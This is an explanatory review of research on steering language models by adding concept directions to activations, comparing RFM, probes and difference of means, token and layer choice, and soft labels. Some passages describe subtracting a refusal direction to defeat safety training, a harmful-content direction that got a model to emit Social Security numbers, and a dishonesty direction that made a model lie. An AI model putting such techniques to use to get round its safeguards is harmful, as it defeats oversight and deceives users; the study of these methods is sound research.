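The training prompts for a fear of marriage already contain an instruction that makes the model act out that fear. Steering reproduces the effect of that instruction, so the natural baseline is the instruction itself. Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, who led the work with Mikhail Belkin, told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting can't. That is most plausible when researchers subtract a direction. Telling a model to refuse works well, so it yields a clear refusal direction, but simply telling a model with safety training to stop refusing usually fails. Subtracting the refusal direction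 therefore does something that no equally simple prompt can.

### Are larger models easier to steer?

The researchers compared several Llama models on the 512 concepts, and Patringenaru quotes their conclusion that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". They expect the method to work on any open model. They couldn't test closed ones such as Claude, because steering requires access to the activations.

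This result has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may represent concepts along cleaner directions, so that the same method finds a better vector, or they may just be better at playing a role. Given an equally good vector for Ada Lovelace, a larger model will probably write a more convincing imitation of her, and GPT-4o will pass more of its answers. A useful control would be to give each model the instruction from the training prompts, without steering, and have the same judge score the answers. If the larger models' advantage were as large under instruction as under steering, there would be no reason to attribute it to cleaner directions.

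*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a post on an internet forum, reports the opposite pattern for a question of fact. Its author made a direction from contrasting pairs about owls and hawks, then used it to steer models of different sizes as they answered what type of bird a caracara is (a kind of falcon). The author counted how often the answers contained "owl" and measured the damage to other abilities with five simple Python problems. Smaller models were much easier to steer into the wrong answer, while the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it.

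One bird and five coding problems are limited evidence, and the two results may not conflict. A model can answer a question about someone's thoughts on life in many voices, but a question about the caracara has a right answer, which a larger model probably knows more securely. Nearly all of the 512 concepts are roles, tastes or moods, so it would be premature to conclude from them that larger models are easier to steer in general.

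### From Python to JavaScript

The first version of the study includes a test where success is easier to define. Beaglehole and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Google's open model Gemma 2 9B a Python program and asked for a different version that did the same thing. The prompt didn't mention any other programming language. They steered the models towards JavaScript.

To find the direction, they used prompts containing a request to translate a program, followed by the first half of the translation. That half was in JavaScript in the prompts labeled 1 and in the original Python in those labeled 0. They took the activation at the last token, where the model is about to continue the code.

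This detail helps explain how a classifier's direction can cause a translation. The predictor learns to distinguish moments when the model is about to continue in JavaScript from moments when it is about to continue in Python, as well as finished code in the two languages. A vector that captures this difference could well change the language of the next token. Once the model has written some JavaScript, it is more likely to continue in JavaScript. It remains unexplained why steering with one fixed vector per layer keeps the program's logic intact.

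A program first checked the language of each output by counting typical fragments, such as "def" for Python and "const" for JavaScript. An output failed unless it had more JavaScript fragments than Python ones. GPT-4o rated the rest from 1 to 5. The RFM did best overall, and the linear and logistic regression probes beat the difference of means. Principal component analysis of paired differences produced no valid translations.

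This is the only numerical steering comparison in the first version in which the RFM outperformed the linear probes. The theory left open whether a nonlinear predictor finds a better steering direction than a linear one, and it seems to have done so for these two models on this one translation task. But most of the gap between the worst and best methods is not due to gradients, since ordinary linear probes also translated programs.

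The complete failure of principal components on program translation is odd, because the same analysis worked well on human languages with similar prompts. Noise is one possible explanation, since programs differ in many ways besides their language, and the paired analysis mostly picked up noise in the earlier two-coordinate example. A wrong sign would also explain a score of zero. Beaglehole and colleagues state a rule for the sign of the AGOP's eigenvectors but none for the principal component, though the human-language results suggest that they dealt with it somehow. Whatever the exact cause, the two tasks are so similar that the failure probably reflects a problem with the set-up.

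To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers picked 15 programs at random from those with a score of 5 and ran them. Fourteen passed at least five test cases, and the last one did too after they deleted an extra curly brace. So a 5 from GPT-4o usually means a working program. But the check covered only the top score, so it would have missed a working program with a score of 3. If GPT-4o marks down unusual but correct code, its ratings could be unfair to any method that tends to produce such code.

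The language check is also loose. Several of its JavaScript fragments, including "if (", "null" and "&&", are common in Java too, and the instructions to GPT-4o don't specify the target language. A good Java translation could therefore have passed, though this was probably rare because the direction was learned from JavaScript.

The study's later version also tests whether steering makes a model better at a narrow task, translating Python to C++, and Patringenaru reports that it did. In the JavaScript test, by contrast, steering has to cause a translation that nobody requested. The C++ result matters for the practical value of steering because improving accuracy is harder than changing style. It is evidence for the gradient outer product only if the RFM also beats a linear probe on this task.

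### Human languages

Beaglehole and colleagues repeated the comparison with English sentences that they steered into Mandarin, German and Spanish. They had OpenAI's o1 model write 100 English statements and questions, then asked the steered model for another version of each sentence with the same meaning. GPT-4o first identified the language of the result and then rated the translation from 1 to 4. The averages were almost identical:

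| Method | Llama: Mandarin | Llama: German | Llama: Spanish | Gemma: Mandarin | Gemma: German | Gemma: Spanish | Mean of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 3.92 | 3.76 | 3.87 | 3.80 | 3.92 | 3.93 | 3.87 |
| Linear regression | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.81 | 3.76 | 3.89 | 3.82 | 3.83 |
| Logistic regression | 3.95 | 3.75 | 3.86 | 3.83 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 3.87 |
| Difference of means | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.86 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 3.93 | 3.88 |
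| Paired principal components | 3.91 | 3.79 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.86 | 3.85 | 3.87 |

Difference of means has the highest overall mean, but by a negligible margin of less than 0.01. No gap between two methods in any column exceeds twice its standard error, assuming the ratings for different methods are independent and the published spreads are standard deviations over the 100 sentences.

The scores don't establish that the five directions are equally good. All the methods scored close to the maximum of 4, and GPT-4o was told not to penalize awkward or excessive wording, so a better direction could hardly have scored higher. The table does show that this kind of steering doesn't require the RFM. Subtracting one average from another is enough to switch a model's language, which is a dramatic change to its output.

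The results for languages and programs suggest that the choice of method matters when the task is hard or the difference between the classes is subtle. This would fit the earlier argument that all the methods recover a large, consistent shift. But two tasks are far too few to confirm it, and the methods' failures might have more ordinary causes.

### One range of coefficients for every method

The choice of steering coefficient could also favour one method over another. For programs, Beaglehole and colleagues tried five coefficients on Llama, from 0.4 to 0.8, and six on Gemma, from 4 to 9. For human languages, the range on Llama was 0.2 to 0.7. They selected the best value and steered all layers. This is better than using one coefficient for everything, since a direction might look bad only because the coefficient was too small.

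A shared range of coefficients may put some methods at a disadvantage. A given coefficient moves the activations equally far with every method, but directions that point differently may need different distances. Suppose that the ideal direction works best at a coefficient of 0.6, and that another method finds a direction whose cosine with the ideal one is also 0.6. To move the activations as far along the ideal direction, that method needs a coefficient of 0.6/0.6 = 1, which is outside the range for Llama. Its best score within the range would then understate what it can do.

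A wider range might not help, because at a coefficient of 1 the second direction also moves the activations by 0.8 at right angles to the ideal direction, and this extra movement may make the text incoherent. The simplest check is whether a method's best coefficient lies at the edge of its range, which would mean the comparison is unfinished.

The researchers also don't mention a separate set of programs or sentences for choosing the coefficient. If they chose it on the same outputs they reported, all the scores are somewhat too high, as with the best-of-five scores for the 512 concepts. This can change the ranking of methods with similar scores. The RFM also had an advantage because the researchers searched more widely over its own settings than over those of the linear probes.

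### Isaac Newton and Cam Newton

Beaglehole and colleagues present some of their evidence as unscored sample answers. In the best-known example, they steered Llama with the direction that separates Isaac Newton from Cam Newton, using questions that would normally be read as being about one or the other. They tried six coefficients, from 0.3 to 0.8, and for each one steered either all layers or all but the last five.

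The question "What is Newton known for?" normally produces an answer about the physicist. When steered with the RFM's direction for Cam Newton, the model correctly described a former quarterback for the Carolina Panthers who took his team to Super Bowl 50 and lost. With the direction from principal components, it described a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers. With the direction from linear regression, it produced a confused answer in which Newton formulated the laws of motion and invented baseball in 1876.

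When the question was whether Newton was born in America, steering with the RFM again gave a correct answer, that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. Steering with principal components gave an answer that placed Isaac Newton's birthplace, Woolsthorpe, in Massachusetts, and steering with linear regression gave one about a made-up football player called Dwayne "The Rock" Newton.

Beaglehole and colleagues conclude that the other two methods had learned a less specific vector. The answers do suggest this, as linear regression seems to have found something like "American sportsman" and the RFM something closer to Cam Newton himself. But the difference disappeared in the opposite direction, when the model was asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments and steered towards Isaac. It described the physicist fluently with both the RFM and linear regression. The linear regression answer correctly credited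 him with *Opticks*, published in 1704. The RFM answer gave his birth year as 1646, about three years late, and the researchers did not mark this as an error.

The case for the RFM here rests on two questions out of three, with no figures for how often each method gets the facts right. The comparison also omits logistic regression and difference of means. Asking a few hundred questions about several pairs of namesakes could settle the matter fairly easily, since the right answers are known.

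A similar display compares the RFM with logistic regression on poetic style, using three everyday questions such as how to treat a cold. The RFM's answers were in verse or close to it. At lower coefficients, logistic regression mostly produced ordinary lists of advice. At the highest coefficient shown, one of its answers broke into short, verse-like lines and another was empty. Logistic regression's direction seems to work over a narrower range of coefficients, which would be a disadvantage, but three questions are too few to rule out an unlucky choice of coefficient.

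Other examples have no comparison. In one, the researchers steered Llama towards rivers and told it that a teller had gone to the bank. It answered that this was a riverbank and that a teller is a person who studies the environment. The steering clearly worked in the sense that the concept dominated the answer, but it also led the model to give a false justification, which a judge that checks only for the concept would not penalize.

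For political opinions, they left the last 7 layers unsteered in two examples and the last 13 in two others. Adjusting the layers for each example is a reasonable way to show what is possible, but we can learn little from it about how often a fixed procedure would succeed.

### A direction for product ratings

Most experiments use labels of 0 and 1, but many concepts come in degrees. Beaglehole and colleagues took Amazon reviews of household appliances and put each into a prompt that asked for a rating out of five. They used the customers' own ratings, from 1 to 5, as labels, trained an RFM to predict them from the activations, and took the top eigenvector of its AGOP as the sentiment direction.

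o1 listed 100 things that people might review. The researchers asked Llama and Gemma to review an "average" version of each one and varied the coefficient from negative to positive. The average rating rose with the coefficient, passing through moderate values. The direction also worked on subjects very different from household appliances. Llama gave a Harry Potter film a bad review and praised a student's poor homework, with details that suited each.

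They take this as a sign that sentiment lies on a rough continuum in the activations. But an average rating of 3 could come from a hundred lukewarm reviews or from fifty very positive and fifty very negative ones. The distribution of ratings at each coefficient would distinguish the two, which matters for anyone who wants to set the tone of a single review.

Beaglehole and colleagues present graded labels as an advantage of the RFM over logistic regression, principal components and difference of means, which need two classes. The advantage over linear methods as a group is smaller than it sounds. Linear regression accepts ratings without any change, and they didn't test it on this task. Difference of means has a simple graded version too:

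$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\bar y)\,x_i ,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average rating. A five-star review pulls $v$ towards its activation and a one-star review pushes $v$ away from its own, while reviews close to the average hardly count. With labels of 0 and 1, it reduces to the ordinary difference of means times a constant.

Graded steering also may not require graded labels. The coefficient is continuous whatever the labels were, so a direction learned from only one-star and five-star reviews might move the ratings just as smoothly. The experiment doesn't include that comparison.

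A nonlinear predictor could still help with ratings, because the step from one star to two may look different in the activations from the step from four to five, perhaps because angry reviews complain about particular faults and good ones don't. A linear predictor must use one slope for the whole scale, while the RFM can fit different slopes at either end. However, steering with the RFM's top eigenvector still uses a single direction.

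### Combining concepts

Two concept directions for the same layer can be added together. With weights $a$ and $b$, the steered activation is

$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \varepsilon\,\big(a\,v_\ell^{(1)} + b\,v_\ell^{(2)}\big).$$

Beaglehole and colleagues combined poetic style with dishonesty in this way. When they requested an explanation for a missing cookie, the unsteered model generated a confession to knocking over the jar, while the steered model generated a rhyme blaming aliens and fairies. They also combined Shakespearean English with harmful content and obtained Social Security numbers written in that style.

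For poetry and dishonesty they used $a = 1.2$, $b = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, which moved the activations 0.48 along the poetry direction and 0.4 along the dishonesty direction. If the two directions are at right angles, the total distance is $\sqrt{0.48^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.62$, close to the coefficient of 0.6 in their examples of poetry alone. A model seems to tolerate only a certain total distance. If so, adding a third or fourth concept would mean moving less along each direction. But the directions may not be at right angles, and two examples are too few to establish a pattern.

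Earlier researchers had reported failures when they added several vectors at the same layer, and Beaglehole and colleagues count their success at this as an advantage of their method. That may be right, but they didn't try combining directions from linear probes or differences of means on the same tasks, and the earlier work used other models, concepts and layers. The formula adds vectors in the same way regardless of how they were found, so if two concepts have nearly perpendicular directions, there is no obvious reason why the sum should work only when the vectors come from an AGOP.

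In one test, the researchers got a steered model to produce ten Social Security numbers in a row, and online verification services accepted them all. Social Security numbers have no check digit, so such a service can confirm little more than that a number falls in a plausible range. Patringenaru notes that it is unclear whether the numbers were real. The model stopped refusing, but that isn't evidence that it had memorized anyone's number.

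### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, steered personality traits with a simpler method. In *Persona Vectors*, they used differences of means to find directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B, which also appears throughout the RFM experiments, and a Qwen model of similar size.

Their procedure gives a language model the name of a trait and a short description. The model writes five pairs of instructions, each with one to show the trait and one to avoid it, along with 40 questions that might bring the trait out. The researchers use half of the questions to find the direction and half to test it. The model under study answers the first half under both kinds of instruction, and a judge model rates how strongly each answer displays the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers discard answers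 that score below 50 when the instruction was to show the trait, or above 50 when it was to avoid it. The persona vector at a layer is the average activation over the tokens of the remaining answers with the trait, minus the same average for those without it. The researchers then steer with the vector from each layer and keep the layer where steering works best.

Chen and colleagues' method differs from the RFM experiments in almost every step apart from the subtraction. They check the model's behaviour and drop the cases where the instruction had no effect, which removes one source of wrong labels. They average over the whole answer, whereas the RFM experiments use a single token from the end of the prompt. They also steer one tested layer at a time, while the RFM experiments steer all or nearly all layers.

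The difference of two averages was enough to give vectors that made the traits stronger or weaker when used for steering. Large coefficients damaged the model's general knowledge, as one would expect from any method. Chen and colleagues also found that adding such a vector for an unwanted trait during further training could keep the model from acquiring it, apparently because the vector already supplied the shift that training would otherwise have produced.

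These experiments don't establish whether persona vectors are better or worse than RFM directions, because the traits, questions and judges all differ. Difference of means did worse than the RFM in the JavaScript experiment, which used one fixed token position and steered every layer. But the same method gives strong control over a model's character with cleaner labels, averages over whole answers and a layer chosen by trial. A fair comparison would also put the RFM and the linear methods through Chen and colleagues' procedure, using the same filtered answers.

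## Why the choice of token and layer changes the result

In January 2026, Davarmanesh and colleagues re-ran the 512-concept benchmark on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They kept the same prompts, RFM, questions and judge, but changed which token supplied the activation. The average score ranged from 27% to 78% depending on the token.

### Four tokens at the end of every prompt

Llama's chat template ends every prompt with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's answer: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a newline. Because these tokens never change, any difference in their activations from one prompt to another must come from the earlier text, which attention mixes in, so all four seem like reasonable places to find a concept. Beaglehole and colleagues used the closing marker.

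| Concept class | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% | 78.6% |
| Lovers of a place | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 77.9% |
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% | 72.7% |
| Named people | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% | 62.7% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |

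These figures are averages over questions and concepts, although the paper describes them as the share of concepts that steering can reach. The researchers pick the best coefficient separately for each question, so a concept can get a full score even if no single coefficient passes all five questions. The comparison between tokens is still fair, because the researchers tried the same coefficients for each token.

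The sample answers suggest why the best token depends on the class. When the model was steered toward a fear of bacteria and asked for the scariest thing in the world, a direction from the closing marker produced a never-ending nightmare, while one from attention-guided tokens produced tapeworms in contaminated water. A direction for "behavioral economist" from the newline produced a cognitive psychologist. In both cases the poorer direction seems to have captured a general quality, such as being frightened or being a social scientist, but lost the specific fear or profession. A mood has no specific object to lose, which would explain how one token can score 99% on moods and 10% on fears. This is a guess from a handful of answers, and nobody has tested it.

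### Choosing the token by attention

Let $A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}$ be the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ at layer $\ell$; a token's weights add up to 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues add up the weights on the $P$ tokens of the prefix that invokes the concept, and choose for layer $\ell$ the token

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t\in\mathcal T}\;\Big(\max_{p\in\mathcal P_c}\;\sum_{j=1}^{P} A^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(X_p)\Big),$$

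where $\mathcal T$ contains the four template tokens and $\mathcal P_c$ the prompts with the prefix. The inner maximum finds, for each token, the prompt in which it puts the most weight on the prefix. The outer one picks the token with the highest such value. Different layers can use different tokens. Trying every combination would mean testing $4^{32}$ of them, about 18 billion billion, whereas the model computes the attention weights anyway when it processes the prompts.

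This raised the average from 49.3% to 78.2%. Some of that gain reflects a weak baseline, since using the opening marker at every layer already gives 61.3%. Using the best fixed token for each class, if it were known in advance, would average 73.5%. The remaining 4.7 points come almost entirely from the experts class, where mixing tokens across layers scored 24 points higher than any single token.

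When the researchers averaged the attention over prompts instead of taking the maximum, the score fell from 78.2% to 73.1%, and for lovers of a place it fell from 77.9% to 52.7%. It isn't obvious why one extreme prompt should be a better guide than the average. If they chose the maximum because it did better on these same concepts, 78.2% is a little optimistic. They also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix, but this worked less well. They attribute this to the prefix also shifting the position of every later token, which makes part of the change unrelated to the concept.

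Attention to the prefix is only a proxy for the concept's presence. A word in the statement can take in information from the prefix in an earlier layer and pass it to a template token, and the template token's direct attention weights on the prefix don't measure this. The rule also can't be used to choose a token for the Wikipedia sentences about the two Newtons, because they have no prefix.

Activations can also be taken from the response instead of the template tokens. *Persona Vectors* averaged them over the whole response, and *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that such averages steered better than activations from the last prompt token. For vectors representing personal values, *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compared the average over all response tokens with averages over the first, middle or last five. The full average had the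 strongest effect in every model. Davarmanesh and colleagues didn't include response tokens in their comparison, so attention-guided selection may not be the best choice.

### Does the token matter more than the algorithm?

Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other ways of finding a direction, using labels of 0 and 1 throughout. The table gives the averages over the five classes.

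| Method | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Newline | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |
| Difference of means | 49.4% | 24.3% | 42.1% | 40.0% | 74.4% |
| Paired principal components | 49.1% | 24.2% | 40.9% | 39.6% | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 26.8% | 44.6% | 41.5% | 69.7% |
| Linear regression | 34.2% | 27.3% | 40.2% | 34.6% | 50.8% |

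On this benchmark, the choice of token matters much more than the choice of algorithm. In an analysis of variance of the 25 averages, the token accounts for 84% of the variation, the algorithm for 8%, and particular combinations of the two for 8%. These shares depend on which options the table includes, but the token still accounts for 74% without the "assistant" column. Difference of means with attention-guided tokens beats the RFM with any fixed token by at least 13 points.

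The RFM has the highest score in three of the five columns, including the most important one. In that column it leads difference of means by 3.8 points, nearly all of it from the experts. It is hard to tell whether this lead exceeds the noise. When the researchers re-ran the RFM with a wider range of coefficients, the score for lovers of a place fell from 78% to 73%. Each score is the best result across the coefficients tried, so adding coefficients can't lower it. Repeating the experiment therefore seems able to change a class's score by about five points.

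Linear regression's poor result is somewhat suspect. Difference of means is also linear and scored 74%, so linear methods can steer well. With centred data, the regression direction approaches the difference of means as the penalty grows, so a large enough penalty should have brought regression's score close to 74%. The largest penalty the researchers tried was 10, which may be small or large depending on the scale of the activations. The RFM's 27-point lead over linear regression is therefore a poor measure of what the gradient outer product adds.

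Hsu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the RFM's developers, provide a second comparison with the token held fixed. They took activations from the last token, used one fixed coefficient per task and averaged accuracy over 11 tasks:

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 51.3% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Logistic regression | 55.1% | 74.3% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 68.0% |
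| Difference of means | 46.8% | 75.9% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 66.6% |

The RFM isn't the best method for any of the four models. With 50 test prompts per task, most of the gaps between methods are within the noise, and the ranking changes when the coefficient varies with the context. Still, these results give no evidence that the RFM finds a better direction for ordinary steering with a last-token activation.

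### Attention values as labels

A prefix has more effect on some prompts than on others. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of asking a model to act as someone afraid of snakes. The instruction changes the model's answer to "What is your greatest fear?" but has little effect on its answer to a question about the color of the sky. With labels of 0 and 1, both prompts still count as full examples of the concept.

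Their second change is to replace the 1 with the attention that the chosen token gives to the prefix:

$$y_p^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{P} A^{(\ell)}_{t_\ell,j}(X_p) & \text{if prompt } p \text{ has the prefix,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

These *soft labels* lie between 0 and 1 and differ from layer to layer. The RFM then learns to predict how strongly the prefix influenced the token, not just whether the prompt contained the prefix. The prompts, the chosen tokens and the algorithm stay the same.

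| Concept class | RFM, 0/1 labels | RFM, soft labels | Linear regression, 0/1 labels | Linear regression, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 91.5% | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Lovers of a place | 77.9% | 95.6% | 31.0% | 84.2% |
| Named people | 62.7% | 93.6% | 39.6% | 80.0% |
| Experts | 78.6% | 96.5% | 52.7% | 81.2% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Average | 78.2% | 94.8% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

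The RFM with soft labels had ten coefficients to choose from, compared with six for the 0/1 labels, which could have inflated its score. But when also given the wider range, the 0/1 labels still averaged 78%, so the extra coefficients don't explain the improvement.

Linear regression gains about 33 points from soft labels, twice as much as the RFM, and this puts it ahead of an RFM trained on 0/1 labels. When both methods use soft labels, the RFM's lead shrinks from 27 points to 11. That remaining lead is the study's strongest evidence for the gradient outer product, but linear regression was the weakest of the five methods to begin with. Logistic regression can also use soft labels, but the paper gives no result for it.

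Difference of means, one of the strongest alternatives with 0/1 labels, is missing from this comparison because its usual form can't use soft labels. It uses a label only to decide which of two averages a prompt belongs to. Changing a label from 1 to 0.3 leaves the prompt in the same group with the same weight, so the direction stays the same. A graded version, which weights each activation by how far the prompt's label is from the average, could use soft labels directly. It would be an informative baseline that takes little compute. If it also scored about 95%, the attention values would explain the result. If it stayed near 74%, the evidence for the RFM would be much stronger than it is now.

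Soft labels help when a concept is stronger in some prompts than in others, but they help little when the concept moves activations in a different direction from prompt to prompt. Robertson and colleagues measured how much this direction varies for 20 concepts. Their "granularity" score compares the agreement among activation differences for the same question with the agreement across all questions. A high score means that the direction changes from one question to the next. Concepts with higher granularity tended to have a lower best steering score (correlation −0.46). Any method that ends with one vector per layer has this problem, including an RFM that uses only its top eigenvector.

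### Larger models and another family

With 70 billion parameters, the advantage of soft labels is less consistent. Davarmanesh and colleagues tested two Llama models, first with the usual 400 prompts per concept and then with 1,200:

| Model | 0/1 labels, 400 prompts | Soft labels, 400 prompts | 0/1 labels, 1,200 prompts | Soft labels, 1,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.4% | 84.3% |
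| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% | 72.1% | 85.9% |

On Llama 3.1 70B, soft labels scored more than 10 points lower than 0/1 labels at the original data size and about the same with three times as many prompts. On Llama 3.3 70B, soft labels helped at both sizes. The researchers argue that extra prompts help only if the labels reflect how active the concept is, which fits the results on Llama 3.3 better than those on Llama 3.1. In this experiment they also scaled the activations to length one and rescaled the soft labels, so the procedure differed slightly from the one that worked on the small model.

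The coefficient ranges also differ for Llama 3.3, where the 0/1 labels had six values from 0.40 to 0.45 and the soft labels had eight from 0.44 to 0.58. The paper reports a check with equal ranges only for the small model. The wider range might therefore explain part of the soft labels' advantage on Llama 3.3, although on Llama 3.1 soft labels did worse despite having ten values to the 0/1 labels' six.

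Davarmanesh and colleagues report that soft labels also improved steering in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In some of their sample answers, however, steering missed the intended concept. They steered the 14-billion-parameter model towards a love of Bogotá and then of Cairo, and asked for its favorite place. Both times it chose Hangzhou, where Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops Qwen, has its headquarters. The direction had apparently captured fondness for a city without specifying which one.

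### Which layers to steer

The third change concerns the layers. Each layer has several attention *heads*, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. For each head, and each prompt with the prefix, the researchers test whether the chosen token gives the prefix more attention than chance would predict:

1. They add up the weights on the prefix tokens to get a total $S$. They leave out the prompt's first token, which attracts a lot of attention whatever it is, and the chosen token's attention to itself.
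2. They shuffle the remaining weights among the positions 500 times and compute the same total after each shuffle, giving $S^{(1)},\dots,S^{(500)}$.
3. They count how often a shuffled total is at least as large as the real one, $\hat p = \tfrac{1}{500}\sum_m \mathbf 1\big[S^{(m)}\ge S\big]$, and call the attention significant at a threshold of 0.01.

For example, if the prefix fills 10 of 50 positions, it gets a fifth of the shuffled attention on average. A head passes only when the prefix's real share is clearly higher. The layer's *concept enrichment score* is the average number of passes across heads and prompts. The researchers rank layers by this score and steer the top $k$.

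They compared steering the top $k$ layers with steering the bottom $k$, for every possible $k$, on 25 concepts, five from each class. Steering the top layers generally worked for far more concepts. In the small Llama model, however, steering all the layers worked best. The 94.8% comes from steering every layer except the first, as Beaglehole and colleagues had done. Llama 3.3 70B did best with about 70 of its 80 layers and almost as well with half of them. On the small model, the choice of tokens accounts for 29 points of the improvement from 49% to 95%, the labels account for 17, and the choice of layers adds none.

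Outperforming the lowest-scoring layers is also an easy test. In the small model, those are the first few and last few layers, which researchers already tended to avoid. A harder test would be a comparison with steering the middle half of the network, chosen without computing any scores.

Layer choice matters more when steering only one layer. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TopoSteer* that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering. No single layer seems to be a good choice for every concept and model. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), the best layer for refusal was 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. *Where to Steer* (2026) reports that the best layer also varies between inputs to the same model, and describes a predictor trained to choose it.

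Robertson and colleagues conclude that many concepts seem impossible to steer because studies test them at only one fixed layer and coefficient, when settings that work exist but are hard to find. They rank layers by how well the differences between paired prompts agree in direction at the last prompt token. Limiting an automated search to the 15 best-ranked layers cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. It noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. Nguyen and colleagues reject this criterion and instead measure how widely the individual differences spread out, using the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. The published results don't settle which rule is better, but both take little enough compute to try.

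The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that accept text, sound and images. In one with 28 layers, a probe identified emotions most accurately at the last layer. Steering towards joy at that layer raised a classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering four layers in the middle and later parts of the network raised it by 0.55. The paper calls this a 26-fold gap, but it compares one layer with four. Steering a single layer in the middle range raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, though the confidence interval just included zero. A weaker effect at the last layer is plausible because a vector added there has no later layers to act on.

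### Where the concept information lies

Davarmanesh and colleagues also use the enrichment scores to map all 512 concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B, scores are highest from about layer 5 to layer 20 and near zero in the first and last layers. This pattern is similar from concept to concept for fears, moods and lovers of a place. It varies more for experts and named people, so a single choice of layers may suit them less well.

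They report that a smaller share of the layers has high scores in the larger models. These layers are mostly towards the front in Llama 3.3 70B and towards the back in the two Qwen models. For named people and lovers of a place, the large Llama model has two separate bands, at layers 10 to 40 and 65 to 75. Relative to depth, the first band is similar to the one in the small model, covering roughly 13% to 50% of the network compared with 16% to 63%. The main differences from the small model are the second band and the late layers in Qwen.

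The scores measure attention to a prefix, which may not show where a concept is located. Every prefix is an instruction, and a model may attend strongly to instructions in certain layers regardless of their subject. The classes also use different templates, so their profiles could differ partly because of the wording. Scoring the same prompts with an irrelevant instruction of equal length, such as one about the format of the answer, would show how much of the pattern comes from the concepts.

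## Setting the steering strength from the context

A steering coefficient that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another. Hsu and colleagues keep the concept direction fixed but compute a separate coefficient for every token at every layer. This raised average accuracy on their 11 tasks by 8 to 13 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the direction. Switching between those methods changed average accuracy by about 3 points at most.

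### The trouble with one coefficient

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested seven ways of writing the prompts that define a steering vector. The vectors from all seven shifted the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely from one input to the next and was often reversed.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, show in a simplified model why the best coefficient should depend on the context. Let $p_0(z)$ be the probability of next token $z$ without steering, and let $M(z)$ be how much one unit of steering raises that token's score. With coefficient $\alpha$, the probability becomes

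$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')\,M(z').$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. Steering raises that average, so the probability of most tokens peaks and then declines, and at high coefficients only the tokens with the largest $M$ remain likely. If the context already favours the concept, the average starts higher and the peak tends to come at a lower coefficient. The model behind this result is very simple (each concept has its own set of tokens, and there is only one layer to steer), but Taimeskhanov and colleagues found similar curves in eleven real language models.

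A fixed coefficient is also slow to find. Hsu and colleagues tried 20 values for each task, from 0.05 to 1 for Llama and from 0.2 to 4 for Qwen. For each value, the steered model answered every tuning prompt in up to 1,024 tokens, and an evaluator scored the answers. The search took about an hour per task on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost three hours on the 70-billion one.

### Sensing vectors

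Contextual steering replaces the constant $\varepsilon$ with a linear function of the activation:

$$\tilde h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell,t} + \big(s_\ell^\top h_{\ell,t} + b_\ell\big)\,v_\ell .$$

The *sensing vector* $s_\ell$ has the same dimension as the activation, and $b_\ell$ is a single number. The direction $v_\ell$ still comes from an RFM, a probe or a difference of means. So the sensing vector determines how far each activation moves, but every activation at a given layer moves along the same line.

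Suppose activations have two coordinates and the concept direction is $v = (1, 0)$. Let $s = (-0.5,\ 0.5)$ and $b = 1$.

| Token | Activation | Coefficient | Steered activation | With a fixed coefficient of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 | (4, 2) | (5.5, 2) |
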